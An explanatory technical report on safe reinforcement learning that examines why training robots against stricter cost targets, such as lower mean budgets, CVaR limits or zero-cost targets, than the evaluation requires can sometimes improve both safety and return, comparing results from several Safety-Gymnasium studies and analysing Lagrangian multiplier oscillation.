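# Why training against stricter safety targets than the evaluation requires can help

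## Strict and loose safety targets, and why the finding is a puzzle

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or rule-breaking. The system has to get as much reward as it can while keeping its cost within a limit. Much of the research uses simulated robots, but developers also apply it to language models, where the reward measures helpfulness and the cost measures harmful content in a response.

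In several experiments, researchers trained a system against a stricter safety limit than it would finally have to meet, or against a limit on its worst cases alone. The system then did better on the looser average measure than one trained against the final limit, which is the natural choice. Sometimes it also did its task just as well, and occasionally better. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023), for example, a standard algorithm performed better and more safely when the limit applied to its worst episodes instead of its average. Elementary optimization theory seems to rule out such gains, at least for a system that finds the best behaviour its limit allows.

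### The problem with a cost limit

A policy, written π, is the trained rule that chooses the system's actions. An episode is one complete run of the task. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses simulated robots whose episodes last at most 1,000 steps. Each step has a reward and a nonnegative cost. In the running tasks, the cost is 1 if the robot exceeds a speed threshold and 0 otherwise. In the navigation tasks, the cost is the number of safety rules the robot is breaking at that step. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, and its cost is the sum of its step costs.

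Both totals vary from one episode to the next, because starting positions differ and chance plays a part. So the standard formulation uses averages. Let J_R(π) be the expected return of a policy and J_C(π) its expected cost per episode. The problem is then:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The budget, d, is the highest average cost that the evaluation allows. Tetteh and Fleming set it at 25, so a robot in one of the running tasks may spend an average of 25 of its 1,000 steps above the speed threshold. This kind of requirement is called a mean-cost constraint. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) defines the problem as a search for the highest return within the set of policies with J_C(π) ≤ d, written Π(d) here.

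Searching inside a set is awkward for a learning algorithm, which would rather have a single number to increase. The Lagrangian method supplies one by charging for cost:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The weight λ, called the multiplier, cannot be negative. Training looks for the policy that maximizes L and the multiplier that minimizes it, which reproduces the original problem. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy is under budget, the bracket is negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the plain return. This form is practical because, for any fixed λ, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step's reward is reduced by λ times its cost, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) sets out.

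Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it along the way. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, give the usual rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Suppose the step size η is a small number such as 0.01, and the budget is 25. If the current policy averages a cost of 35, the multiplier rises by 0.1 and harm is penalized more heavily. If the average drops to 15, the multiplier falls by 0.1. The max keeps the multiplier from going below zero, which would reward the policy for harm. In practice the multiplier often overshoots and swings back. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traced this to the form of the update rule.

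### Three ways to be stricter than the test

The simplest way to make training stricter is to compare J_C with a target d' below the budget d in the update, without changing the rest of the method. For example, Tetteh and Fleming trained policies against mean-cost targets of 10 and 5 but kept a budget of 25 for evaluation.

Another way is to keep the number and change what it applies to. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst share α of cases. (Finance knows it as expected shortfall.) With α = 0.1 it is the average over the worst tenth, and with α = 1 it is the ordinary mean. The exact definition is:

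CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, the calculation is easier than it looks: sort the episodes by cost and average the ten most expensive. Some authors label the same quantity by the share they leave out, so that the worst 5 per cent appears as "CVaR 95". A limit on CVaR is a tail-focused target. Keswani and colleagues build one into training by putting the CVaR of recent episodes where J_C stood in the multiplier update, and then they report mean cost in their benchmark results, so their training target is stricter than their test.

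The strictest kind of constraint is per-case, requiring every episode to stay within d. *Saute RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) aims to meet this constraint "almost surely", meaning with probability one. The method gives the policy a running balance of its remaining budget and replaces the reward with a penalty once the balance falls below zero.

How do these relate to the mean? Split the episodes into the worst share α and the rest, and let B be the average cost of the rest. Then:

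mean = α · CVaR_α + (1 − α) · B

Every episode in the worst share has a cost at least as high as any episode in the rest, so B cannot exceed CVaR_α. The mean is a weighted average of the two, so it cannot exceed CVaR_α either. A policy whose CVaR is at most 25 therefore has a mean of at most 25 for any cost distribution. Keswani and colleagues use this split to prove that, for the same policy and limit, the violation signal from CVaR is never weaker than the one from the mean. Kim and Oh (2023), in *TRC*, call CVaR constraints "more conservative" than constraints on expected cost because they focus on the tail.

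Keeping the mean cost within a budget does not guarantee that CVaR stays within it. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Against a budget of 25, its mean of 10 passes easily, but its CVaR at α = 0.1, the average over the worst tenth of episodes, is 100, four times the budget. The policy passes on the mean because of cancellation, in which very safe cases offset unsafe ones. Eckel and colleagues similarly object that the mean treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. A policy with a cost of exactly 10 in every episode would have the same mean and, under the basic update, would produce exactly the same change in λ. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a single mean constraint also pools costs across situations within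 the task, so it cannot guarantee safety in any particular one.

Costs are never negative, so B is at least zero, and CVaR_α is at most the mean divided by α. A policy with a mean cost of 25 can therefore average at most 250 over its worst tenth. The 90/10 policy reaches this bound because all its cost falls in the worst tenth.

The stricter targets do not all lie on a single scale of strictness. The table adds two invented policies to the 90/10 example, with a budget of 25 and a lower training target of 10.

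| Costs over 100 episodes | Mean | CVaR (α = 0.1) | Mean ≤ 25 | Mean ≤ 10 | CVaR ≤ 25 | Every episode ≤ 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 at 0, 10 at 100 | 10 | 100 | yes | yes | no | no |
| all at 20 | 20 | 20 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 95 at 0, 5 at 40 | 2 | 20 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The 90/10 policy meets the lower mean target but fails the tail limit, while the policy with a steady cost of 20 meets the tail limit but fails the lower mean target. A low enough mean target would guarantee the tail limit, but with α = 0.1 it would have to be 2.5, a tenth of the budget. Every policy that meets any of the stricter targets also meets the loose limit (the column headed "Mean ≤ 25"), and this is enough to create the puzzle.

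### Why strictness should not pay

Write V*(d) for the highest expected return of any policy in Π(d). A policy with a mean cost of at most 10 also has a mean cost of at most 25, so Π(10) lies wholly inside Π(25). The best policy in the smaller set is therefore available in the larger one too, where it may meet better competition. Hence, for any d' below d:

V*(d') ≤ V*(d)

The same holds for a limit of d on CVaR or on every episode, because those policies also form a subset of Π(d). In a proof about CVaR-constrained problems, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use the same fact that a set of allowed policies cannot have a better optimum than a larger set that contains it. The argument holds for any shape of problem and any kind of network, provided that both searches cover the same family of policies, both find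 the true optimum, and "cost" means the same thing in training and in the test.

Part of the experimental finding is consistent with the inequality. Training against a lower target should produce a lower mean cost, and the return can stay the same if the looser budget was not limiting it. But a higher return from the stricter target contradicts the inequality.

Theory also puts a figure on what strictness ought to cost. Let λ* be the optimal multiplier, and suppose that the best policy for budget d also maximizes L when λ = λ*. Then no policy scores above V*(d) on L. Take any policy whose mean cost is at most d'. Its return can be no higher than V*(d) plus λ* times (J_C − d), and J_C − d is at most d' − d, which is negative. So:

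V*(d') ≤ V*(d) − λ*(d − d')

Each unit of tightening lowers the return by at least λ*. For a very small change, and where V* is smooth, the drop is almost exactly λ* per unit, which is why economists call the multiplier a shadow price. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, gives a simple example in which (x − 2)² is minimized with x no larger than 1. The best choice is x = 1, where the loss is 1 and the multiplier is 2. Tightening the limit to 0.99 raises the loss to 1.0201, an increase of very nearly 2 × 0.01.

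*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through two cases closer to the subject. In the first, an operator decides when to replace an ageing engine, with a budget of 0.2 on the discounted share of decisions that are replacements. The best return is 4.6727 and the multiplier is 6.0909. Solving the problem again with slightly different budgets shows the return changing at the same rate, so cutting the budget by 0.01 would lower the best return by about 0.061. In the second, a factory maximizes profit under a carbon budget of 31.35. Solving this problem exactly gives a best return of 186.4 and a price of 1.20 for each unit of carbon.

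The survey also ran a learning algorithm on the factory problem, and the result departs from the theory. Over ten runs, the Lagrangian version of Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, settled on a multiplier of 1.40, average emissions of 28.44 and a return of 178.4. Its emissions were about 2.9 units below a budget it was free to use up. At the true multiplier, that unused budget accounts for at least 3.5 of the 8 points of lost return. Some of the rest is an artefact of cutting the simulated runs short, and with standard errors of around 4 on both emissions and return, the sum is rough. Still, the learner did not find the best policy, which randomizes between dirty and clean energy in one state where the learner's policy does not. The inequalities above compare the best policies at two targets, so they don't show how far below the best a given algorithm will end up at either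 one.

One might hope to dissolve the puzzle by pointing out that these problems are non-convex, meaning roughly that the space of solutions is full of bumps and dead ends. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, largely close that exit for mean-cost constraints. They prove that the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the original one, if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets the limit with room to spare. The proof turns on mixing. Take two policies, average how often each visits every situation and takes every action there, and some third policy has exactly those averaged frequencies. Its return and its expected cost are the same averages of the originals'. It follows that V* is concave in the budget: each further unit of tightening costs at least as much as the one before. Neural networks change little,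 since a sufficiently flexible network loses as little as one likes. (CVaR is not a simple average of this kind, so the mixing step does not carry over to tail limits as it stands. The subset argument does.)

A shadow price measures only how the best achievable return responds to small changes in the safety limit, after the policy has adapted. Where the budget is slack, the shadow price is zero and a slightly stricter limit does not reduce that return, which may explain some reports of safety with no loss of return. In a non-convex problem, an algorithm can also stop at a point that satisfies the usual conditions for an optimum without being one, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns, and the multiplier there need not equal the true shadow price. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana et al., 2021) notes that even the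 optimal multiplier may be uninformative about the optimal policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* states that the Lagrangian method is guaranteed to reach the optimum only in the limit of infinite data, which no experiment has.

### Where a gain could come from

If a stricter target yields a higher return within the same budget, one of the argument's assumptions has failed. The algorithm may have stopped further from the optimum under the loose target than under the strict one. It may have had too little data to estimate costs accurately. The cost in training may differ from the cost in evaluation, as it does slightly whenever training discounts later costs and evaluation counts them in full. Or the two runs may have differed in something besides the target.

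Researchers have proposed explanations that draw on each of these failures. One is that cost swings above and below the target as the multiplier swings, so a lower target keeps the peaks under the budget. Another is that costs recorded during training understate the costs of the finished policy, and a margin makes up the difference. A third applies mainly to tail-focused targets, which change the size and direction of the corrections that the policy receives and may lead the optimizer to better solutions. A fourth is that a strict target changes what the system explores during training and therefore what it learns from. Sceptics doubt that strictness causes the gain and credit other differences between the methods, such as extra networks or more careful tuning.

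## What the robot-control experiments found

Most of the evidence on strict training targets comes from Safety-Gymnasium, the set of simulated robot tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use. Its usual budget is 25 per episode. The tasks fall into two groups, and the results differ widely between them.

In the locomotion tasks, a simulated body (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper, Walker2d, Humanoid or Swimmer) learns to run. Speed earns reward, and only speed above a threshold counts as unsafe, so a robot that settles just below the threshold avoids violations and gives up little reward. In the navigation tasks, a point-like robot or a small car has to reach a goal, press the right button, push a block or drive in circles, with hazards or walls in the way. A hazard can lie on the shortest route, and in the goal and button tasks the layout changes every episode. Returns reach the thousands in locomotion but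 only the tens in navigation, so they can be compared only within a task.

### Ten tasks scored on mean cost

Keswani and colleagues trained six algorithms on ten of these tasks, using five random seeds and a cost limit of 25. They then ran each finished policy for 30 episodes without exploration noise and averaged the return and the cost. Four of the algorithms applied the limit to mean cost. The other two, WCSAC and their own SL-SAC, applied it to CVaR with α = 0.5, which is the average cost over the worst half of cases.

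The most informative comparison is between WCSAC (worst-case soft actor critic) and SAC-Lagrangian. Both build on soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that gives the policy a small reward for varied behaviour to keep it exploring. SAC-Lagrangian trains a network to predict the expected future cost and penalizes the policy by λ times the prediction. WCSAC predicts the full distribution of future costs and penalizes the policy for the average of the upper part. SL-SAC also makes other changes, including extra reward-predicting networks and noise added during their training, so its scores don't isolate the effect of strictness.

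Each cell below gives the mean return, then the mean cost.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian (mean) | WCSAC (worst half) | SL-SAC (worst half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1707 / 13.7 | 2846 / 10.6 | 3104 / 3.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 2777 / 7.2 | 2814 / 0.0 | 2828 / 0.0 |
| Hopper | 935 / 18.6 | 1040 / 15.4 | 1293 / 12.5 |
| Swimmer | 14.1 / 26.9 | 18.2 / 16.3 | 13.1 / 2.4 |
| Walker2d | 2582 / 28.2 | 2705 / 29.1 | 3004 / 5.1 |
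| Humanoid | 5142 / 0.25 | 2995 / 7.2 | 5184 / 0.0 |
| CarGoal1 | 11.9 / 17.3 | 10.3 / 6.8 | 22.2 / 10.1 |
| PointGoal1 | 15.0 / 20.0 | 5.5 / 3.2 | 11.0 / 16.9 |
| CarCircle1 | 19.6 / 29.3 | 17.0 / 15.8 | 17.7 / 8.9 |
| PointCircle1 | 71.6 / 29.0 | 36.4 / 10.7 | 46.7 / 19.2 |

The most striking result was on Ant, where WCSAC earned two thirds more return than SAC-Lagrangian at a slightly lower cost. SAC-Lagrangian had almost half its budget left over, so the cost limit does not explain its low return. SL-SAC's policy, with a return of 3104 and a cost of 3.6, would also have satisfied the constraint that SAC-Lagrangian trained against. SAC-Lagrangian therefore stopped at least about 1,400 points below V*(25), the best return that the budget allows. The difference in return between WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian is far larger than the standard errors (13 and 136), but the difference in cost (10.6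 against 13.7) is within standard error.

WCSAC had a lower mean cost than SAC-Lagrangian on eight of the ten tasks and a higher return on five, all of them locomotion tasks. It did better on both measures on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Swimmer, which elementary theory seems to rule out, but outside Ant the margins are small or noisy. For example, WCSAC's mean cost of 15.4 on Hopper has a standard error of 38, and its return of 18 on Swimmer has a standard error of 15.

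In navigation the strict target behaved as theory predicts. WCSAC lowered the mean cost on all four tasks and also lowered the return on all four. On PointGoal1 the cost fell from 20.0 to 3.2 and the return from 15.0 to 5.5, although the looser policy was already within budget. (On the two circle tasks SAC-Lagrangian was over budget, so some of its extra return was never available to a compliant policy.)

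The Humanoid results contradict the finding entirely. SAC-Lagrangian had a cost of 0.25 and a return of 5,142, while WCSAC had a higher cost and little more than half the return. All four mean-cost methods had returns over 5,100 with costs of 0.3 or less. The budget was so loose that they didn't need a stricter limit, so something other than the limit must have made WCSAC do much worse.

SL-SAC had a lower cost than SAC-Lagrangian on every task and a higher return on six. Its results against other mean-cost methods were more mixed. TD3-Lagrangian, which uses the usual multiplier with a different learning algorithm, had a return of 69.6 on PointCircle1 at a cost of 4.0, better on both measures than either CVaR method. SAC-PID, which adjusts the multiplier more steadily, reduced the cost on Ant to 4.6, but its return was only 1823, so a low mean cost evidently does not produce the high return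 by itself.

A comparison within a single algorithm avoids many of these complications. Keswani and colleagues trained SL-SAC with α at 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 (the ordinary mean). Smaller values of α gave lower average cost during training, while with α = 1 the cost often swung around the threshold or exceeded it. Returns stayed competitive at every setting. This is good evidence that strictness can lower mean cost without an obvious loss of return. It is weaker evidence that strictness raises return. Keswani and colleagues do not claim that here, and they present the sweep as learning curves without final scores.

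The experiments also included MetaDrive, a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, where each collision or departure from the road added 1 to the cost and the budget was only 0.1 per episode. SL-SAC and WCSAC did clearly better than the mean-cost methods. SL-SAC settled at a lower average cost than the baselines while keeping a high return, but no method got its cost down to 0.1.

### Ant in a second set of experiments

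Tetteh and Fleming also trained SAC-Lagrangian on Ant with a budget of 25. Over three seeds, their policies averaged a return of 2909 and a cost of 2.9. Both figures are better than WCSAC's in the table. Compared with SL-SAC, their return is within about 200 points and their cost is slightly lower. If their run is the fair baseline, most of the reported gain on Ant disappears.

Both teams drew on the same software library, OmniSafe, for their SAC-Lagrangian settings, so the 1,200-point gap shows how much these baselines can vary. The difference is reversed on HalfCheetah, where SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost was 7.2 in one set of experiments and 308 in the other, more than twelve times the budget.

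Tetteh and Fleming also built their own WCSAC, with α = 0.1, and it did badly on three of four locomotion tasks. Its return was −683 on Ant, 481 on Walker2d and 1016 on Hopper, where the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes (the CVaR) was 180. It did well only on HalfCheetah, with a return of 2756 and a CVaR of zero. They held λ fixed at 5 instead of adjusting it towards a limit, so these runs test a heavy penalty on tail cost more than a strict target.

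Their version of WCSAC treats future costs as normally distributed, which gives CVaR a convenient form:

CVaR_α = mean + k · (standard deviation), with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / α

Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The factor k is about 0.2 at α = 0.9, 0.8 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1. A limit of 25 on the CVaR works like a mean-cost target of 25 minus k standard deviations. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, that target is about 23 at α = 0.9, 17 at α = 0.5 and 7.5 at α = 0.1. Strictness therefore varies widely among CVaR-trained policies, and the margin shrinks as a policy's costs become more uniform.

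### Lowering the target and changing nothing else

The most direct test of the finding keeps the algorithm fixed and changes only the cost target. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah and Hopper with mean-cost targets of 25, 10 and 5. (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is another standard algorithm, which limits how far each update can move the policy.) They ran every finished policy for 100 episodes and checked whether the average cost of the ten worst episodes was at most 25. For each algorithm and task, they list the policy with the highest return among those that passed.

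| | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1693, trained at 10 | none passed |
| Hopper | 1000, trained at 5 | 1319, trained at 5 |

In all three cases where a policy passed the tail test, the passing policy with the highest return was trained with a target below 25. Policies trained at 25 either failed the test or passed with a lower return. PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah failed even with a target of 5.

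The experiment used a single seed, and picking the best result favoured the stricter targets, because there were two of them and only one target of 25. If the target made no difference, a stricter one would still come out best in three independent cases with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. A lower mean target also helps a policy pass a test of the tail. The comparison does not show whether a policy trained at 25 might have had a higher return while passing the looser test on mean cost.

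Averaged over three seeds, SAC-Lagrangian trained at the ordinary target of 25 had a mean cost of 308 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, so it exceeded the limit it was trained against. PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost on HalfCheetah was 548. These training failures leave plenty of room for a lower target to help. On Hopper, though, PPO-Lagrangian trained at 25 met the mean budget, with a cost of 7.5 and an average return of 517. The single run at a target of 5 had a return of 1319 and a CVaR of zero, which means that all 100 episodes had zero cost if costs are nonnegative. Its return was more than one standard deviation (597) above the average of the three runs at 25, but a single run is not decisive evidence that the lower target improves both safety and return.

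On HalfCheetah, a lower target made SAC-Lagrangian safe, but its reward stayed far below that of the best safe policy. Its best passing policy scored a reward of 1693, while OQ-SAC, the paper's own method, averaged 2868 with zero cost. OQ-SAC holds λ fixed, penalises the worst quarter of predicted costs and steers exploration towards promising actions. A variant that penalises mean cost instead did at least as well.

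### Where stricter constraints destroyed the return

In navigation the same authors found almost the opposite. On PointGoal1, three standard mean-cost algorithms earned returns of about 25 with mean costs of 47 to 52, twice the budget, while the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 110 to 134. To bring the tail down, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraint:

- a learned test of whether the robot can still avoid a violation, which switches the policy from pursuing reward to pursuing safety when the answer is no;
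- a running balance of the remaining budget, as in Saute RL;
- a multiplier that responds to the tail cost of the last ten training episodes;
- a network that predicts the spread of future costs for each situation and action, with a charge on the upper part.

The experiments covered 38 configurations, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on the button task PointButton1, each with one seed. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but the tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. No fully evaluated configuration on PointGoal1 brought the tail cost down to 25 or below. Among the methods that use a multiplier, only settings with λ close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over budget. On PointButton1, return stayed near zero at every level of strictness, and CVaR ranged from 200 to 420.

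This is worse than the theoretical trade-off, in which a policy gives up return but gains safety. A robot that stood still away from the hazards would have a low return and no cost. These learners lost return and still hit hazards. Optimization failure can therefore make a strict target look worse than it should, as it can for a loose target on Ant.

OQ-SAC did not solve the problem, as its mean cost was higher than SAC-Lagrangian's on each of four navigation tasks: 58 against 55 on PointGoal2, 99 against 45 on PointButton1, 88 against 49 on CarButton1 and 20 against 8 on PointPush1. OQ-SAC uses a fixed multiplier that does not respond to the budget, so the comparison is weak evidence about CVaR limits themselves. It does show that focusing on the tail of the cost distribution does not automatically lower the mean.

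Tetteh and Fleming relate the difference between the groups to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all 200 of OQ-SAC's test episodes stayed within budget, with a median return of 2931. On Walker2d, 99.5 per cent did, with a median return of 2962. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but they made up only 7 per cent of the total. On this account, a strict target works when safe, rewarding behaviour is common enough to reinforce, and fails when the robot does nothing useful in most safe episodes.

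The idea is plausible, but part of the association follows from the definitions. If ten or more of 100 episodes have a cost above 25, the ten worst must average above 25. Passing the tail test therefore requires at least 91 safe episodes, and a passing policy with a high return will nearly always have many episodes that are both safe and rewarding. We can't tell from measurements of the finished policy whether the learner failed to find such behaviour or none was possible in the task.

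To vary the difficulty within one task, the authors changed the number of hazards on PointGoal1 and kept OQ-SAC's settings the same.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

Except with two hazards, the cost in the tail rose with the number of hazards. With two, the robot earned no reward and was safe in 94 of 100 episodes, but the other six must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce a CVaR of 116. The study used one seed and found no safe setting, so it does not identify the point at which control of the tail fails. The paper also acknowledges that every task where some method controlled the tail was a locomotion task and every task where none did was a navigation task. Any other difference between the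 two groups could be responsible.

### Evidence from other algorithms and another robot

*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* found a gain from limiting the worst episodes. Its appendix compares PPO-Lagrangian with PPO-CVaR, a version whose limit applies to the worst half of episodes, and the gain appeared in both environments tested. The researchers had little reason to flatter PPO-CVaR, which they included as a competitor to their own method, SIM. However, the paper shows the result only as learning curves, and WCSAC, which also limits CVaR, did poorly in the same comparison.

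The main experiments in that paper also show a benefit of starting with a looser limit. The final cost limit was 18, but the starting policy was trained at 28 because the looser limit let it discover more episodes with high returns. SIM then learned to copy episodes that had a high return and cost at most 18, and to avoid the rest. It earned the highest return of the constrained methods in six Safety-Gymnasium environments while staying safe. The second stage judges every episode separately, which is stricter than limiting the mean cost, so the success came from combining a loose first stage with a strict second one.

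Many of these comparisons are harder to interpret because the methods use different base algorithms. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) built every method on TD3 with the same network design. A simulated wheeled robot with a laser scanner had to cross a ten-metre arena with eight obstacles. Each step within half a metre of an obstacle added 1 to the safety cost, and a collision ended the episode. They trained with five seeds and tested on ten fixed routes.

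VIA limits the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). It reached the goal in 98.3 per cent of runs and collided in 1.7 per cent. RCPO, the best of the methods that limit mean cost, reached the goal in 90 per cent and collided in 4 per cent. But RCPO had a lower mean cost than VIA, 1.17 against 1.52, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 for each. Two other CVaR methods did worse than RCPO on success, collisions and mean cost, so the type of limit does not by itself determine how well a method performs.

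The paper also tests VIA at different values of α. In the notation used here, success fell from 98.3 per cent at α = 0.1 to 90 per cent at α = 0.5 and 86 per cent at α = 0.9, while collisions rose from 1.7 to 10 and then 12 per cent. The paper does not report mean costs for these tests. Part of VIA's mechanism works much like lowering the mean-cost target. Its multiplier rises when the mean cost exceeds a target, which is 10 minus a running estimate of the cost that only a share α of episodes exceed. A smaller α raises the estimate and so lowers the target.

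Strictness helped this navigating robot because a crashed robot never arrives. He et al. point out that avoiding the worst cases and completing the task are therefore the same goal here. Strictness ruined the robots on PointGoal1 because safety and return conflict in Safety-Gymnasium's goal tasks, where a robot can drive through a hazard, record a safety violation and keep collecting reward.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) reports less favourably on strictness. It uses WCSAC as a baseline on a Safety Gym navigation task with a budget of 8, and sets α = 0.9 because this "almost risk-neutral" version had performed best on both reward and cost. It gives no figures for other values. Even α = 0.9 is slightly stricter than constraining the mean cost, by about a fifth of a standard deviation if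 costs are normally distributed. The report is therefore evidence against a large margin, but it doesn't show whether a small one is better than none.

### A target of zero

The strictest mean-cost target is zero. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero means that practically every episode has zero cost, and the mean-cost and per-case constraints become the same. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues for this target wherever any violation would be catastrophic, because positive budgets "conflate the problem specification with an algorithmic hyperparameter". The objection, in this report's terms, is that a budget of 25 serves as both the evaluation limit and a training setting, though the best value for one may not be the best for the other.

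Wagner and colleagues report that, with a zero target, existing methods tend either to remain unsafe or to become safe but do the task badly. One example is constrained policy optimization (CPO), which looks for the best policy near the current one that meets the safety limit. If it finds none, it ignores reward and reduces safety violations as fast as it can. The researchers show how this can go wrong in a small problem with two decisions. At the first, action a leads to a rewarding state and the alternative leads nowhere useful. In the rewarding state, action a risks a safety violation and action b is safe. The best policy picks a and then b, and has no violations.

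Suppose the untrained policy picks each action half the time. Going to the rewarding state is then risky, because the policy makes the wrong choice there half the time. CPO's updates therefore never make the policy more likely to go there, even though the remedy is to correct the choice it makes once there. The policy becomes safe, but its return can never exceed half the optimum. A perfect optimizer with the same zero target would lose no return.

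SB-TRPO keeps the zero-cost target but changes how the policy is updated. At each step, it calculates the largest cost reduction possible within the permitted distance, requires only a fixed fraction β of that reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the return. For finite problems and β below 1, an idealized version provably converges to the lowest possible cost and the highest return available at that cost. With β = 1, the rule reduces to CPO's and the guarantee on return no longer holds. In the reported Safety-Gymnasium experiments, SB-TRPO combined high safety with strong task performance, while CPO under the same zero-cost constraint often had low cost but poor reward. The amount of cost reduction required at each step can therefore matter as much as the target itself.

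The table puts the main comparisons together. Where a cell has two numbers, the looser target or the mean-cost method comes first.

| Setting | Kind of strictness | Effect on mean cost | Effect on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Keswani and colleagues | Worst half (WCSAC) against the mean | 13.7 to 10.6 | 1707 to 2846 |
| Humanoid, Keswani and colleagues | Worst half (WCSAC) against the mean | 0.25 to 7.2 | 5142 to 2995 |
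| Four navigation tasks, Keswani and colleagues | Worst half (WCSAC) against the mean | Lower on all four | Lower on all four |
| SL-SAC sweep, Keswani and colleagues | α from 1 down to 0.2 | Lower during training | Competitive throughout |
| HalfCheetah and Hopper, Tetteh and Fleming | Mean-cost targets of 10 and 5 against 25 | Not compared directly; tail within budget in three of four cases | Best tail-safe policy came from a stricter target in all three |
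| PointGoal1 and PointButton1, Tetteh and Fleming | Four families of stricter constraint | Far over budget in the multiplier settings that kept their return | Near zero as penalties grew |
| Two environments, *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* | Worst half (PPO-CVaR) against the mean | Lower | Higher |
| Arena with obstacles, He and colleagues | Worst tenth (VIA) against the mean (RCPO) | 1.17 to 1.52 | Task success 90% to 98.3% |
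| VIA sweep, He and colleagues | α from 0.9 down to 0.1 | Not reported | Task success 86% to 98.3% |
| Safety Gym navigation, Jiang and colleagues | WCSAC at different α | Best near the mean (α = 0.9) | Best near the mean (α = 0.9) |
| Safety-Gymnasium, Wagner and colleagues | Zero-cost target | Often low with CPO; high safety with SB-TRPO | Often poor with CPO; strong with SB-TRPO |

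## First explanation: the penalty weight oscillates and a margin absorbs it

Under the Lagrangian method, cost usually oscillates around the limit. When cost exceeds the limit, the multiplier rises until the policy becomes cautious, then falls until cost climbs again. If this cycle is the problem, a stricter target helps by lowering cost throughout the cycle. Peaks that would have exceeded a budget of 25 now stay below it, so the policy passes the test wherever in the cycle training stops.

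### Why the multiplier overshoots

Each update adds η(J_C − d') to the multiplier λ. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past values of J_C − d'. Engineers call this integral control, and *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* attributes the oscillations to it.

Suppose the target is 25 and a multiplier λ of 1 would be just enough to hold cost steady. Training starts with λ at 0 and a policy that costs 45. While λ is below 1, cost keeps rising because reward outweighs the penalty. Once λ passes 1, cost starts to fall, but λ keeps growing as long as cost is above 25. When cost is back at 25, λ is at its peak and the penalty is much too heavy, so cost drops well below the target. λ then shrinks, but cost keeps falling until λ is below 1 again. Cost then rises and crosses 25 just as λ reaches its lowest point,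 so the policy violates the limit again. λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after cost does, and Stooke's team saw this lag in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot.

A simple model reproduces the cycle. Let cost c fall in proportion to how far λ exceeds its balancing value λ*:

dc/dt = −k(λ − λ*) and dλ/dt = η(c − d')

Together these give d²c/dt² = −kη(c − d'), the equation of a spring without friction. Cost follows a sine wave centred on d'. If training starts at cost c₀ and multiplier λ₀, the amplitude A of the wave satisfies

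A² = (c₀ − d')² + (k/η)(λ₀ − λ*)²

In real training, the curvature of return and cost with respect to the policy's parameters damps the oscillation somewhat, and with enough damping the oscillation dies out. The PID paper still reports oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments.

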